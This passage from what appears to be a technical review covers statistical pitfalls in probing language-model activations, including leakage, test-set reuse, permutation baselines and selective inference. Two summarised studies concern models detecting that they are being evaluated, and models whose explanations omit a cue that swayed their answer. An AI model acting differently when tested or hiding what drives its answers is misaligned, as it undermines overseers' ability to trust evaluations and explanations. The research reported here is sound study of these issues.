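Which groups to hold out depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A random split is appropriate for a detector that will only be used on more questions about the same people. If the claim is about truth in general, the people, topics and phrasings in the test set should all be new. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains on seven types of scenario and tests on the eighth. It also fits separate probes for Chinese and English, so no probe is trained on translations of its test items.

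Stricter splits remove leakage, but they also require the probe to extrapolate and can leave fewer suitable training examples, so a lower score does not prove that the random split was misleading. Some probes extrapolate well. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* held out each of five types of error in turn, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for all of them.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and fitted probes to tell their activations apart. Keeping each question in one fold lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at worst. In four of the five models, the probes worked almost equally well on a different set of exam questions. But on paraphrases of the original questions, the AUROC fell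 to near chance, a weakness that neither the grouped split nor the new exam questions had exposed.

An AUROC far below 0.5 on a new kind of data can be informative, because it means the probe still ranks the examples, but largely in reverse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on one kind of honesty or lying in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on others. A probe trained on lies told under inverted expectations had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each kind, so a direction fitted to one kind can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists.

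When splitting data, it is easy to overlook that one model may have written all the sentences. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write thousands of sentence pairs with and without concepts such as ambition and envy, each pair following the structure of a sentence from a book. They split the sentences 70/10/20 for training, validation and testing, and a probe for ambition reached about 91 per cent accuracy in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. They caution that this accuracy may be slightly misleading because GPT-4o wrote all the sentences from the same instructions. Having people, or at least a different model, write the test sentences would address this.

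Test sentences from the same source as the training sentences also share their correlations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from an artificial grammar and made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together in the training data. Probes identified the concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Testing on a random split of the correlated sentences could easily miss this decline, because a probe that confuses the two concepts would still be right most of the time. Simple cues in the wording can remain even after a grouped split, which is why *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with classifiers that see only the words.

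Grouping also affects error bars. Suppose 1,000 test sentences come from 20 templates, every sentence from a template has the same label, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The test set is about as informative as 64 independent sentences, because 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.3) is about 64. Yen allows for this by resampling whole people instead of individual claims when computing confidence intervals. This made little difference because 67 positive claims came from 63 people.

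### Using the same test set repeatedly

A test set loses its value if the researcher keeps consulting it. If a researcher sees a disappointing test plot, changes the prompt, refits the axis and looks again, they are using the test labels to choose the analysis. The resulting bias is harder to correct than the bias from picking the best of 32 layers, because nobody can list all the analyses the researcher might have tried.

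Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a mild case of test-set reuse. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 test points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their imaginary analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold in both. The analyst then chose the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set and predicted the label by a vote of these features. The classifier was right more than 63 per cent of the time on both sets, so the test set seemed to confirm the result, but on fresh data it was right half the time. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same points to check the features and the final classifier.

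Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program compares the answers from the training and test sets. If they roughly agree, it confirms the training answer and reveals nothing more. If they disagree, it returns a deliberately noisy correction, and it can give only a limited number of these. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result, and when 20 of the features were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

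Thresholdout is less practical for most concept directions. In the simulation, which used 10,000 test points, it treated differences of up to about 0.04 as agreement. The achievable tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so with 100 sentences it would be about 0.4, far too wide to distinguish a good probe from a useless one.

In *TACET*, Abuah (2026) applies a budget to claims instead. In this programming language for data analysis, each claim about a data set uses up part of a shared allowance for error, and a claim that the data support restores some of it. The language also checks whether observations come in clusters and, if they do, blocks tests that assume otherwise. A public leaderboard of 134 coding systems implies 8,911 claims that one system beats another. Abuah tested these claims in two orders, both fixed without reference to the results,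 and in neither order could any claim be supported within the budget.

For language models, researchers can usually write new test sentences after settling the analysis, and use them only once. If new examples are hard to get, they can set aside a final test set at the start, do all the exploration by cross-validation on the rest, and report how many times anyone looked at the final set.

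## Which comparison with chance is the right one?

Whether a gap of 1.4 standard deviations is impressive depends on how large a gap chance would produce. Some researchers estimate this by replacing the fitted direction with random ones. Others shuffle the labels but keep the fitted direction, and still others shuffle the labels and fit a new direction to them. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same gap. Only the last repeats the circular step in the original analysis, which is fitting the direction to the same labels used to measure the gap.

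### Random directions, shuffled labels and refitting

Random labels typically produce a gap of this size along the difference of means with 50 examples per class and an effective dimension of 50, so a sound test should not flag it as unusual.

The researcher can draw a random direction by picking each weight independently from the same normal distribution. A covariance-matched direction comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so it tends to point towards the directions in which they vary most. In both cases, the researcher leaves the labels unchanged. In a shuffled-label test with a fixed projection, the researcher keeps each point's score and shuffles the labels among the points. In a refitted shuffled-label test, the researcher shuffles the labels, fits a new direction to them, and measures the gap between the new groups along that direction.

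| Comparison | Question | Typical gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Does the fitted axis separate the classes better than an arbitrary direction? | 0.2 |
| Covariance-matched random directions | Does it do better than an arbitrary direction of high variance? | 0.2 |
| Shuffled labels, fixed projection | Are the scores along this axis related to the labels? | 0.2 |
| Shuffled labels, refitted projection | Does the method find a larger gap for these labels than for arbitrary ones? | 1.4 |

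The fitted axis should be compared with axes refitted to shuffled labels. Its gap of 1.4 is much larger than the 0.2 for a random direction, but the fitting method searched all directions for one that suits the labels, and a random direction involves no such search. Shuffling the labels without refitting doesn't fix this, because the axis still suits the old labels. Refitting repeats the search, and it produces a gap of 1.4 for arbitrary labels too.

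The refitting has to repeat every step that used the labels. A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers must find the best of 32 again after each shuffle, and must score the new axis against the shuffled labels, not the original ones. For Gaussian data, a difference of means fitted to random labels has the same distribution as a covariance-matched random direction. Scoring it against the original labels therefore turns the refitted test into the covariance-matched one, and the typical gap falls back to 0.2.

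A test that refits the projection to each set of shuffled labels is valid for small samples but may miss real differences. In the isotropic example, a true difference of 2 standard deviations raises the gap only from 12.8 to 13.0, and the gap from shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A test at the 0.05 level would detect the difference only about 30 per cent of the time. With an effective dimension of 50, the same difference would produce a gap of about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for shuffled labels, and the test would almost always detect it.

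### Turning shuffles into a p-value

Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels *B* times and counts the shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. The permutation p-value is

*p* = (1 + count) / (1 + *B*).

The formula adds ones to count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. It assumes that, if there is no effect, every arrangement of the labels was equally likely (exchangeability). The real labelling is then one more random draw, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top 5 per cent.

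The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a language model for word categories at 32 points during training and uses 20 shuffles per category. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real labels must score higher than all 20 shuffles to reach the 0.05 level. More shuffles also make the p-value estimate more precise. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007.

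Exchangeability can fail if the labels are correlated with another property. If the animal names are shorter than the tool names, the activations may differ because of length, and researchers who shuffle the labels freely would attribute the difference to meaning. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) therefore shuffles category labels only among words of similar length. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles within groups of tokens matched on several properties, including frequency and length.

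Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, use two permutation tests that differ in how well they meet this assumption. They fit directions for emotional qualities, such as pleasantness, to word vectors in Polish, English and French, then measure the cosine between the directions for two languages. To test whether the directions agree, they shuffle the word ratings within each language and refit both directions. The real cosines were higher than those from all 1,000 shuffles.

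To test whether the directions differ between two languages, Sikora and colleagues pool the words of both, shuffle the language labels and refit. But the English list has 13,915 words and the French one 1,031, and the lists cover different vocabulary. They acknowledge that exchangeability is only approximate, so a low p-value could reflect the choice of words rather than a difference in meaning.

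### Shuffling grouped items

If related items share a label, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole groups. The 1,000 sentences from 20 templates in the earlier example are only as informative as 64 independent ones. If the templates are labeled at random and the effective dimension is 50, the in-sample gap will be about 1.8 standard deviations. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences gives a gap of about 0.45, so the test would find an effect nearly every time, even though the labels are random. Shuffling the labels of whole templates gives the correct gap of about 1.8.

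*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) handles this problem in recordings of brain activity, where one person contributes many short segments. For one model, it shuffles diagnoses among participants and gives all of a person's segments the same new diagnosis. For another, it averages each person's segments into a single point before fitting a probe. That probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.860, while shuffled diagnoses gave 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114 (*p* = 0.0099). For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the AUROC was 0.670, which was not significantly better than chance at the 0.05 level (*p* = 0.099).

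Having few groups limits how small the p-value can be, however many sentences each group contains. Six templates can be labelled with three in class A and three in class B in only 20 ways. Swapping A and B leaves the refitted gap unchanged, so the real labelling and its swap both give the observed gap, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

If each true statement has a false counterpart, the researcher should shuffle the labels differently, by swapping them within randomly chosen pairs so that every pair keeps one of each label. With 12 pairs there are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to do this, few enough to try them all.

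### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced a related comparison for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task such as identifying parts of speech by itself, so that its accuracy would reveal little about the activations. They therefore built control tasks that give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might belong to class 7 in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label.

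Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the control task has a selectivity of 7 points. They found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not very selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to which layer represented parts of speech better.

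A control task is a grouped shuffle in which each word is a group, so every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. Because the same word can appear in both the training and test sentences, a probe can score well above chance on new sentences even though the labels are random. If Hewitt and Liang had given each occurrence its own random label, held-out accuracy would have fallen to chance, and they would have missed the memorisation. Selectivity is a single difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task, so a researcher needs many random control tasks to learn how much it varies by chance.

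### The Granularity Axis

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, applied several of these comparisons to one direction and got very different p-values. They asked language models to play 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals (a worried parent) through groups, organisations and institutions to nations and global bodies (the president of the World Bank). For each role, they averaged the activations over 1,200 responses. They then computed the direction by subtracting the average of the 30 roles in the two lowest levels from the average of the 30 in the two highest, leaving out the middle level.

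At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between the roles' scores and their levels was 0.947. This correlation is mostly in-sample, since 60 of the 75 roles helped to define the axis. The researchers ran four tests with 20,000 repetitions each. Three of them also tested the cosine between the axis and the first principal component of the 75 roles, which PCA finds without labels.

| Test | Rank correlation, Qwen3-8B | Rank correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine, Qwen3-8B | Cosine, Llama-3.1-8B |
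|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the levels, keep the axis | *p* = 0.00005 | 0.00005 | – | – |
| Shuffle all 75 levels, rebuild the axis | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Shuffle high and low among the 60 fitted roles, rebuild | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Contrast 30 random roles with 30 others | 0.132 | 0.072 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |

The ordering has the smallest p-value possible with 20,000 shuffles when the axis is fixed, but it is not significant in either model when the axis is rebuilt. Qin and colleagues explain that the fixed test takes the axis as given, while rebuilding it also accounts for how they chose its endpoints. They do not treat the order of all five levels as an independent finding.

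The fixed test is far too lenient. The 75 role vectors have an effective dimension of 3.39, so fitting an axis to random levels should typically give a rank correlation of about 0.2. That is close to the 0.05 significance threshold for 75 roles, so the fixed test would find about half of all meaningless labellings significant.

But circularity does not explain the rebuilt result either. If the researchers had scored each rebuilt axis against its own shuffled levels, even the largest of 20,000 correlations should have been only about 0.5, yet about 13 per cent reached 0.947. The appendix doesn't specify which levels they used for scoring, but they probably used the original ones throughout. Contrasting 30 random roles with 30 others produces no shuffled levels, so they must have scored that test against the original levels, and its p-value is almost the same (0.1315 compared with 0.1310).

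In that case, the p-value of 0.131 means that about one random contrast in eight orders the roles as well as the real one does. This is plausible because the first component accounts for 52.6 per cent of the variance. Any contrast between two random sets of roles picks up much of that component, and scores along a typical random contrast should correlate at about 0.93 with scores along the first component. If the first component already orders the roles by level, many random contrasts will too. The non-significant result would then show that the order can be found without the labels, not that fitting to the labels created it.

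The cosine test avoids this ambiguity, because the levels enter it only through the axis. The real cosine in Qwen3-8B was 0.972. A random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the first component, but a rebuilt contrast between random roles would have one of about 0.6. The second comparison is stricter, but still only about 20 of the 20,000 shuffles matched the real cosine. This is good evidence that the levels are related to the main direction of variation among the roles.

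Evidence for the five separate steps is weaker. The middle level's position between the others was significant in the rebuilt test (*p* = 0.020 in Qwen and 0.005 in Llama), but the gap between the two highest levels was not significant in any test. In Qwen, the two highest levels had average scores of 22.6 and 23.3, compared with 0.5 for individuals.

Held-out data also support the ordering. When Qin and colleagues held out roles, the rank correlation was 0.934 in both models, although Qwen's level averages were no longer perfectly in order. In a separate experiment, they wrote descriptions at five levels for eight domains, such as housing and education. They fitted the axis on seven domains and tested it on the eighth. The average rank correlation was between 0.887 and 1.000, depending on the model and the token position. But all eight domains used nearly the same sentence for a given level,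 so a direction that tracks the wording would also transfer to the eighth domain.

Adding the axis to the models' activations during generation also shifted their answers to questions about personal problems. Llama's average rating rose from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale from individual to large-scale reasoning, and Qwen's rose from 2.17 to 2.67. Random directions did not reproduce these shifts. Subtracting the axis lowered Llama's ratings on broader policy questions from 4.5 to 3.1, but 42.5 per cent of the answers became repetitive or incoherent.

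None of the comparisons with chance can show what the models are responding to. Three of the five prompt templates include the level's name, for example in an instruction to answer as an entity of that level. The ordering also appeared with the other two templates, so the level names are not the whole explanation, but the models could still be responding to differences in vocabulary, authority or time horizon between the role descriptions.

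### What random directions can exclude

A comparison with random directions tests whether any direction would have given the same result. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, fitted difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models, then removed each direction from the activations. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, this reduced the separation between classes by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. In every combination, removing the concept direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions. With ten draws the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the consistency across combinations is more persuasive than any single test.

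Henry notes that the random baseline mostly reflects the width of the model, *d*. Removing a random direction removes about 1/*d* of the variance, which is 0.02 per cent in 4,096 dimensions. Removing a covariance-matched direction removes about 1/*D*, where *D* is the effective dimension, or 2 per cent if *D* is 50. The covariance-matched direction is therefore a much more demanding comparison.

The control with random directions rules out that removing any direction destroys the separation, which is what Henry designed it to do. It cannot rule out that a direction fitted to arbitrary labels would remove the separation between those labels equally well. Removing a difference-of-means direction always eliminates the difference between the averages used to fit it, at the layer where the researcher removes it. A direction fitted to random labels would therefore also beat random directions at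 that layer. The sample size of 250 sentence pairs per concept, rather than this control, makes chance an unlikely explanation for Henry's results.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) compared a fitted direction with random ones to check whether it reflects a model's awareness of being tested. They fitted the direction to 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and used it to distinguish real conversations from prompts in an honesty test. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

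Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data, because every direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The spread matters more than the average, and it was narrow, so most random directions separated the prompts poorly. Since the researchers highlight the best layer, the fairest comparison would be with the best layer in each random run.

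Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but a comparison with random directions cannot establish this. Real conversations and test prompts also differ in length, topic and style, and a direction that tracks any of these could separate them better than random directions do. Swapping the labels within a random selection of the 16 pairs and refitting would test whether the contrast between user and evaluator matters. Ruling out style as the explanation would also require test prompts that match the real conversations in other respects.

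Random directions were a better comparison for another of their questions, whether the direction predicts when a model says it is being tested. They had not fitted the direction to those statements, so the comparison did not need to repeat any circular fitting. The highest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in all six models. In four of them, it was lower than the highest correlation for random directions.

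### When geometry is not enough

A comparison can still be too easy to beat after matching the covariance. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found this in *What Would Falsify It?*, which tested whether language models use a cue when explaining their answers. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that identified which option the cue named, erased them from the activations, and measured how far the start of the explanation shifted towards what a different cue would have produced.

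The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, although it was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself. It was clearly larger than the effect of covariance-matched directions in all three runs, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the upper confidence limit for this share must be below 50 per cent, so the result failed this test. A researcher who had used only the covariance-matched comparison would have accepted it.

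This is probably because both the real and the shuffled fits start from differences between activations with two versions of the cue. Shuffling scrambles which options the cues named, but the resulting direction still points roughly where changing a cue moves the activation. A covariance-matched direction reflects variation in the activations from any source, including differences between the questions. The shuffle also changed which pairs of options occurred together, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the labels.

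Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations, because directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the shuffled-label directions changed the activations about as much as erasing the real ones, so edit size does not explain the failure. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a test that replaced the cue's component instead of erasing it. But in that test the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, so edit size alone could explain the pass.

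## Can the same data be used twice and still give a valid test?

Yes, if the test accounts for how the first use of the data affected the second. The refitted shuffled-label test does this by rerunning the analysis many times. Selective inference methods instead calculate the correction from assumptions about the noise. Those assumptions are hard to justify for a neural network, but the calculation for a difference-of-means axis is short and gives the z-score that random labels produce.

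### Conditioning on the selection

Suppose scientists measure many quantities, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and select only the measurements above 1 or below −1. They then use those same measurements to test whether each quantity is zero, with the usual cutoff of ±1.96 for a 5 per cent error rate. If the true value is zero, a measurement has a 31.7 per cent chance of being selected and a 5 per cent chance of falling beyond the cutoff. Among the true zeros that the scientists test, the error rate is therefore 5/31.7, or about 16 per cent.

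Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, use this example to argue that a test should control the error rate among the hypotheses that researchers actually test. In their words, "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." A test can do this by comparing each measurement with a truncated normal distribution, which here is the normal curve with the part between −1 and 1 removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of one. This raises the 5 per cent cutoff to 2.41. A measurement of 2.1 has an ordinary p-value of 0.036 and a conditional p-value of 0.036/0.317, or 0.11.

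The same reasoning applies to picking the best layer. Suppose a researcher computes independent z-scores for eight layers, and the highest is 2.5. If that layer had been chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value would be 0.006. But it was chosen because its score exceeded all the others, so Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, compare its score with a normal distribution truncated at the second-highest score. If the second-highest score is 1.0, the p-value is 0.006/0.159, or 0.04. If it is 2.3, the p-value is 0.58, because a score that has to exceed 2.3 will often exceed 2.5 by chance.

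A simpler correction compares 2.5 with the highest of eight random scores, which gives a p-value of 0.05 whatever the runner-up scored. This tests whether any layer has a signal, whereas the conditional test concerns the winning layer. Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees because a correction for the number of candidates can fail when the wrong candidate wins. They simulated a contest in which only one candidate had a real effect and computed 90 per cent confidence intervals with such a correction. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent when a candidate with no effect had won. However, conditional intervals become so wide after a near tie that their expected width is infinite.

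### Clusters found in the same data

Researchers without labels sometimes colour a plot by clusters that an algorithm found in the activations. The algorithm produces groups with different averages even when it splits a single cloud of points, so an ordinary test on the same activations nearly always finds a difference in means.

Holding out data doesn't solve this problem. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered one part of a random data set and assigned each remaining point to the nearest cluster. Because the assignment depended on the points' positions, it also created a difference between the new groups, and ordinary tests still rejected the null hypothesis far too often. Labels such as "true" and "false" avoid this problem because they come from outside the activations.

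The test that Gao and colleagues developed keeps all the points.

1. Cluster the data and measure the distance between the averages of two clusters.
2. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, leaving all other points in place.
3. Find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
4. Among those distances only, compute the probability that chance would produce one at least as large as the observed distance.

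In one of their examples, the averages were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The comparison therefore excludes distances below 2.8, just as the first example excluded the middle of the normal curve.

This test and its extension to k-means, described in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022), both require the noise covariance. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) shows that estimating the covariance from the clustered data causes problems, and gives a test that avoids the estimate. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level in the 2026 paper's k-means simulations.

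| Test | No real difference | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 85–100% | – |
| Chen and Witten, covariance estimated within clusters | 16.1% | – |
| Chen and Witten, covariance estimated from all points | Below 5% | 18% |
| Chen and Witten, true covariance | About 5% | 78% |
| Chen and Gao | 5.7% | 99% |

The within-cluster estimate of the noise is too small because k-means minimizes the spread within clusters. The estimate from all points is too large when real groups exist, because it includes the distance between them.

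Chen and Gao also applied their test to a neural network's representations. They used a pretrained language model to compute a 384-number embedding of each patient's review of a drug, then reduced the embeddings to 20 principal components. With 100 reviews each for birth control, depression and acne, k-means recovered the three conditions almost perfectly. The ordinary p-values were below 10⁻⁶⁶, and the selective ones were between 0.0005 and 0.005. They then clustered 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two groups. The p-value was about 10⁻¹³ with the ordinary test and 0.14 with the selective test.

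The second result shows that an ordinary p-value of 10⁻¹³ for two clusters of embeddings can be worthless. The negative reviews may still form more than one group, since 75 reviews may be too few to detect a modest difference.

### The largest gap over all directions

A labelled projection poses an easier problem, because the researcher knows the classes beforehand and chooses only the direction. If the researcher may pick whichever comparison looks best, the solution is to compare the result with the distribution of the best comparison under the null hypothesis. Harold Hotelling's 1931 test does this, and Henry Scheffé and S. N. Roy published general versions of the method in 1953.

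For the running example, with 50 randomly labelled points per class in 4,096 dimensions and isotropic noise, the argument takes four steps.

1. Along a direction *w* of length one, fixed in advance, the z-score is the gap divided by its standard error: *z*(*w*) = *w* · (*m*_A − *m*_B) / (σ√(2/*n*)). With random labels it follows a standard normal distribution.
2. Let *v* be the vector (*m*_A − *m*_B) / (σ√(2/*n*)). Its 4,096 coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and *z*(*w*) = *w* · *v*.
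3. The product *w* · *v* is largest when *w* points along *v*, which is the difference-of-means direction. Its value there is the length of *v*.
4. The length of a vector of *d* independent standard normal variables follows a chi distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. For large *d*, its mean is about √*d* and its standard deviation about 0.7.

The fitted axis therefore has a z-score of about 64, which is the gap of 12.8 standard deviations divided by its standard error of 0.2. This would be extremely significant on a standard normal distribution, but the correct distribution is centred at 64, so the p-value is about one half. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the z-score would have to exceed 65.2.

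Conditioning on the fitted direction gives the same answer. For isotropic Gaussian noise, the length of *v* is independent of its direction, so knowing the direction does not change the distribution of the gap. The test of Gao and colleagues also uses this chi distribution, but truncates it to account for the clustering, which is unnecessary when the groups are fixed in advance.

Searching over directions makes real differences harder to detect. If the class means are two standard deviations apart, a researcher who knew the right direction in advance would expect a z-score of 10. A researcher who fits the direction to the data expects √(4,096 + 100), or 64.8, which is still below the cutoff. The test detects the difference about 29 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the refitted shuffled-label test. If the data are split in half, with 25 points per class to fit the direction and 25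 to test it, a one-sided test detects the difference only about 19 per cent of the time.

When activations are correlated, the effective dimension *D* replaces *d*, and the typical z-score is about √*D*. If *D* is 50, random labels give a z-score of about 7, which would still look like overwhelming evidence when judged against a standard normal distribution.

### Hotelling's test and its limits

The chi distribution requires a known σ and isotropic noise. Hotelling's test requires neither. As Chen and Gao note, his statistic *T*² is the largest squared t-statistic over all projections of the data, and the direction that attains it is the one that LDA finds. It is therefore the natural test for a two-class LDA plot. For *N* = 2*n* Gaussian points and random labels,

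(*N* − *d* − 1) / ((*N* − 2)*d*) × *T*²

follows an F distribution with *d* and *N* − *d* − 1 degrees of freedom. Since *T*² is *n*/2 times the squared gap along the LDA axis, a researcher can read the result directly off the plot.

If the researcher first reduces the 100 activations to 20 principal components without using the labels, the test is still valid. Random labels then produce a typical LDA gap of 1.0 standard deviations, and a gap has to exceed 1.3 to be significant at the 0.05 level, compared with 0.4 for a single direction fixed in advance.

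Hotelling's test needs at least *d* + 2 points. With fewer, data piling makes the largest t-statistic infinite for every labelling.

One replacement compares the total variation between the classes with the total variation within them, without inverting a covariance matrix. Chen and Gao describe a version of this ratio for two groups:

*R* = (*N* − 2) × (sum of squares between classes) / (sum of squares within classes).

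When the noise is isotropic and the labels are random, *R* follows an F distribution with *d* and (*N* − 2)*d* degrees of freedom for any σ. In the running example, *R* has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

Correlated activations would make this test badly wrong. If their effective dimension is 50, the standard deviation of *R* is about 0.2, so an ordinary fluctuation to 1.2 would look like a nine-sigma result. In 1958, Arthur Dempster proposed correcting for this by estimating the effective dimension from the data and using it in place of *d*. Other options are to reduce the activations to a few principal components and apply Hotelling's test, or to shuffle the labels and refit, which works in any number of dimensions.

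### Splitting each observation in two

Data thinning splits every observation into two independent parts, so that all the points take part in both fitting and testing. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) gives recipes for several families of distributions. For a normal observation *Y* with mean μ and known variance σ², the researcher chooses a share ε between 0 and 1, draws random noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

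*Y*₁ = ε*Y* + ζ and *Y*₂ = (1 − ε)*Y* − ζ.

The two parts add up to *Y*. The shared *Y* contributes ε(1 − ε)σ² to their covariance and the shared ζ contributes −ε(1 − ε)σ², so the covariance is zero. Because the parts are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The first part contains a fraction ε of the information about μ, and the second contains the rest. A researcher can therefore cluster the points using their first parts and test for a difference between the clusters using the same points' second parts, which ordinary data splitting does not allow.

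Thinning gains little for a labelled projection when there are plenty of similar sentences. In the running example, thinning with ε = 0.5 makes the axis and the test exactly as noisy as splitting the sentences in half would.

An activation is a vector, so ζ needs the same covariance structure as the noise in the activations. If the researcher underestimates the variance, the two parts remain positively correlated. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the assumed variance is 20 per cent too low in every direction. The correlation between the parts is then 0.11, which in the running example produces a gap of 0.11 × 12.8, or about 1.4 standard deviations, in data that should show none. With an effective dimension of 50, the false gap would be about 0.16. Overestimating the variance makes the correlation negative and can hide a real difference.

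Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* that a single multivariate normal observation can't be split into independent, informative parts unless its covariance is known. Several observations from the same class can be rotated to form new independent ones without knowing the covariance. But each new observation mixes several old ones, so, as Chen and Gao point out, a point clustered in one part has no counterpart in the other.

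Data fission leaves the two parts dependent. The researcher adds noise with any convenient covariance, explores the first part, and then tests the second using its distribution conditional on the first. This works for any method of exploration, even an informal one. However, Neufeld and colleagues warn that the quantity of interest can be hard to extract from the conditional distribution, and that standard software does not do this.

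Fithian and colleagues suggest another way to waste less data, which they call data carving. The researcher uses one part of the data to choose what to test, then runs the test on all of the data, conditional on that choice. Carving is more powerful than splitting, but it generally requires a new calculation for each selection rule.

### What is the noise in a deterministic network?

Both thinning and the post-clustering tests treat an observation as a true mean plus noise. In a deterministic network, the noise has to be the variation among inputs, as in the earlier formulas. Chen and Gao implicitly treat the variation among their drug reviews as noise.

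The covariance of the noise is then the covariance of activations within a class. This has to be estimated, and a reliable estimate in 4,096 dimensions takes many thousands of sentences. A researcher with that many could hold some out for the test instead of using the same data twice.

The activations would also need to be roughly normal, which is doubtful because of outlier dimensions. Chen and Gao simulated data with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Their test still controlled false positives after k-means clustering, but gave too many after hierarchical clustering with average linkage. A significant result for clusters of activations may therefore reflect the non-normal shape of a single group rather than two separate groups.

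Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, instead model the noise as being in the network's input. They run gene measurements through a neural network, cluster the representations, and test whether individual genes differ between the clusters. They trace the measurement noise through the network's layers to find which inputs would have led to the same clusters. The method requires a known noise covariance and a network trained on other data. They also cite earlier selective tests for image segmentation, attention maps of image models, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence the output most.

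Unlike measured gene activity, a sentence has no obvious source of error. One could treat paraphrases as noisy versions of the same sentence, but they are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. Text sampled at random from a model is a better source of noise. Qin and colleagues averaged activations over 1,200 responses for each social role. Each average has sampling noise, and a researcher could estimate its covariance from the individual responses. Thinning those averages would test whether the pattern among the 75 roles is stable over repeated responses, but not whether new roles follow the same pattern.

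### Screening many features

Interpretability researchers often search thousands of features for those that respond to a concept. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In a set of 32,000 features, a researcher might find hundreds that seem to track positive or negative sentiment.

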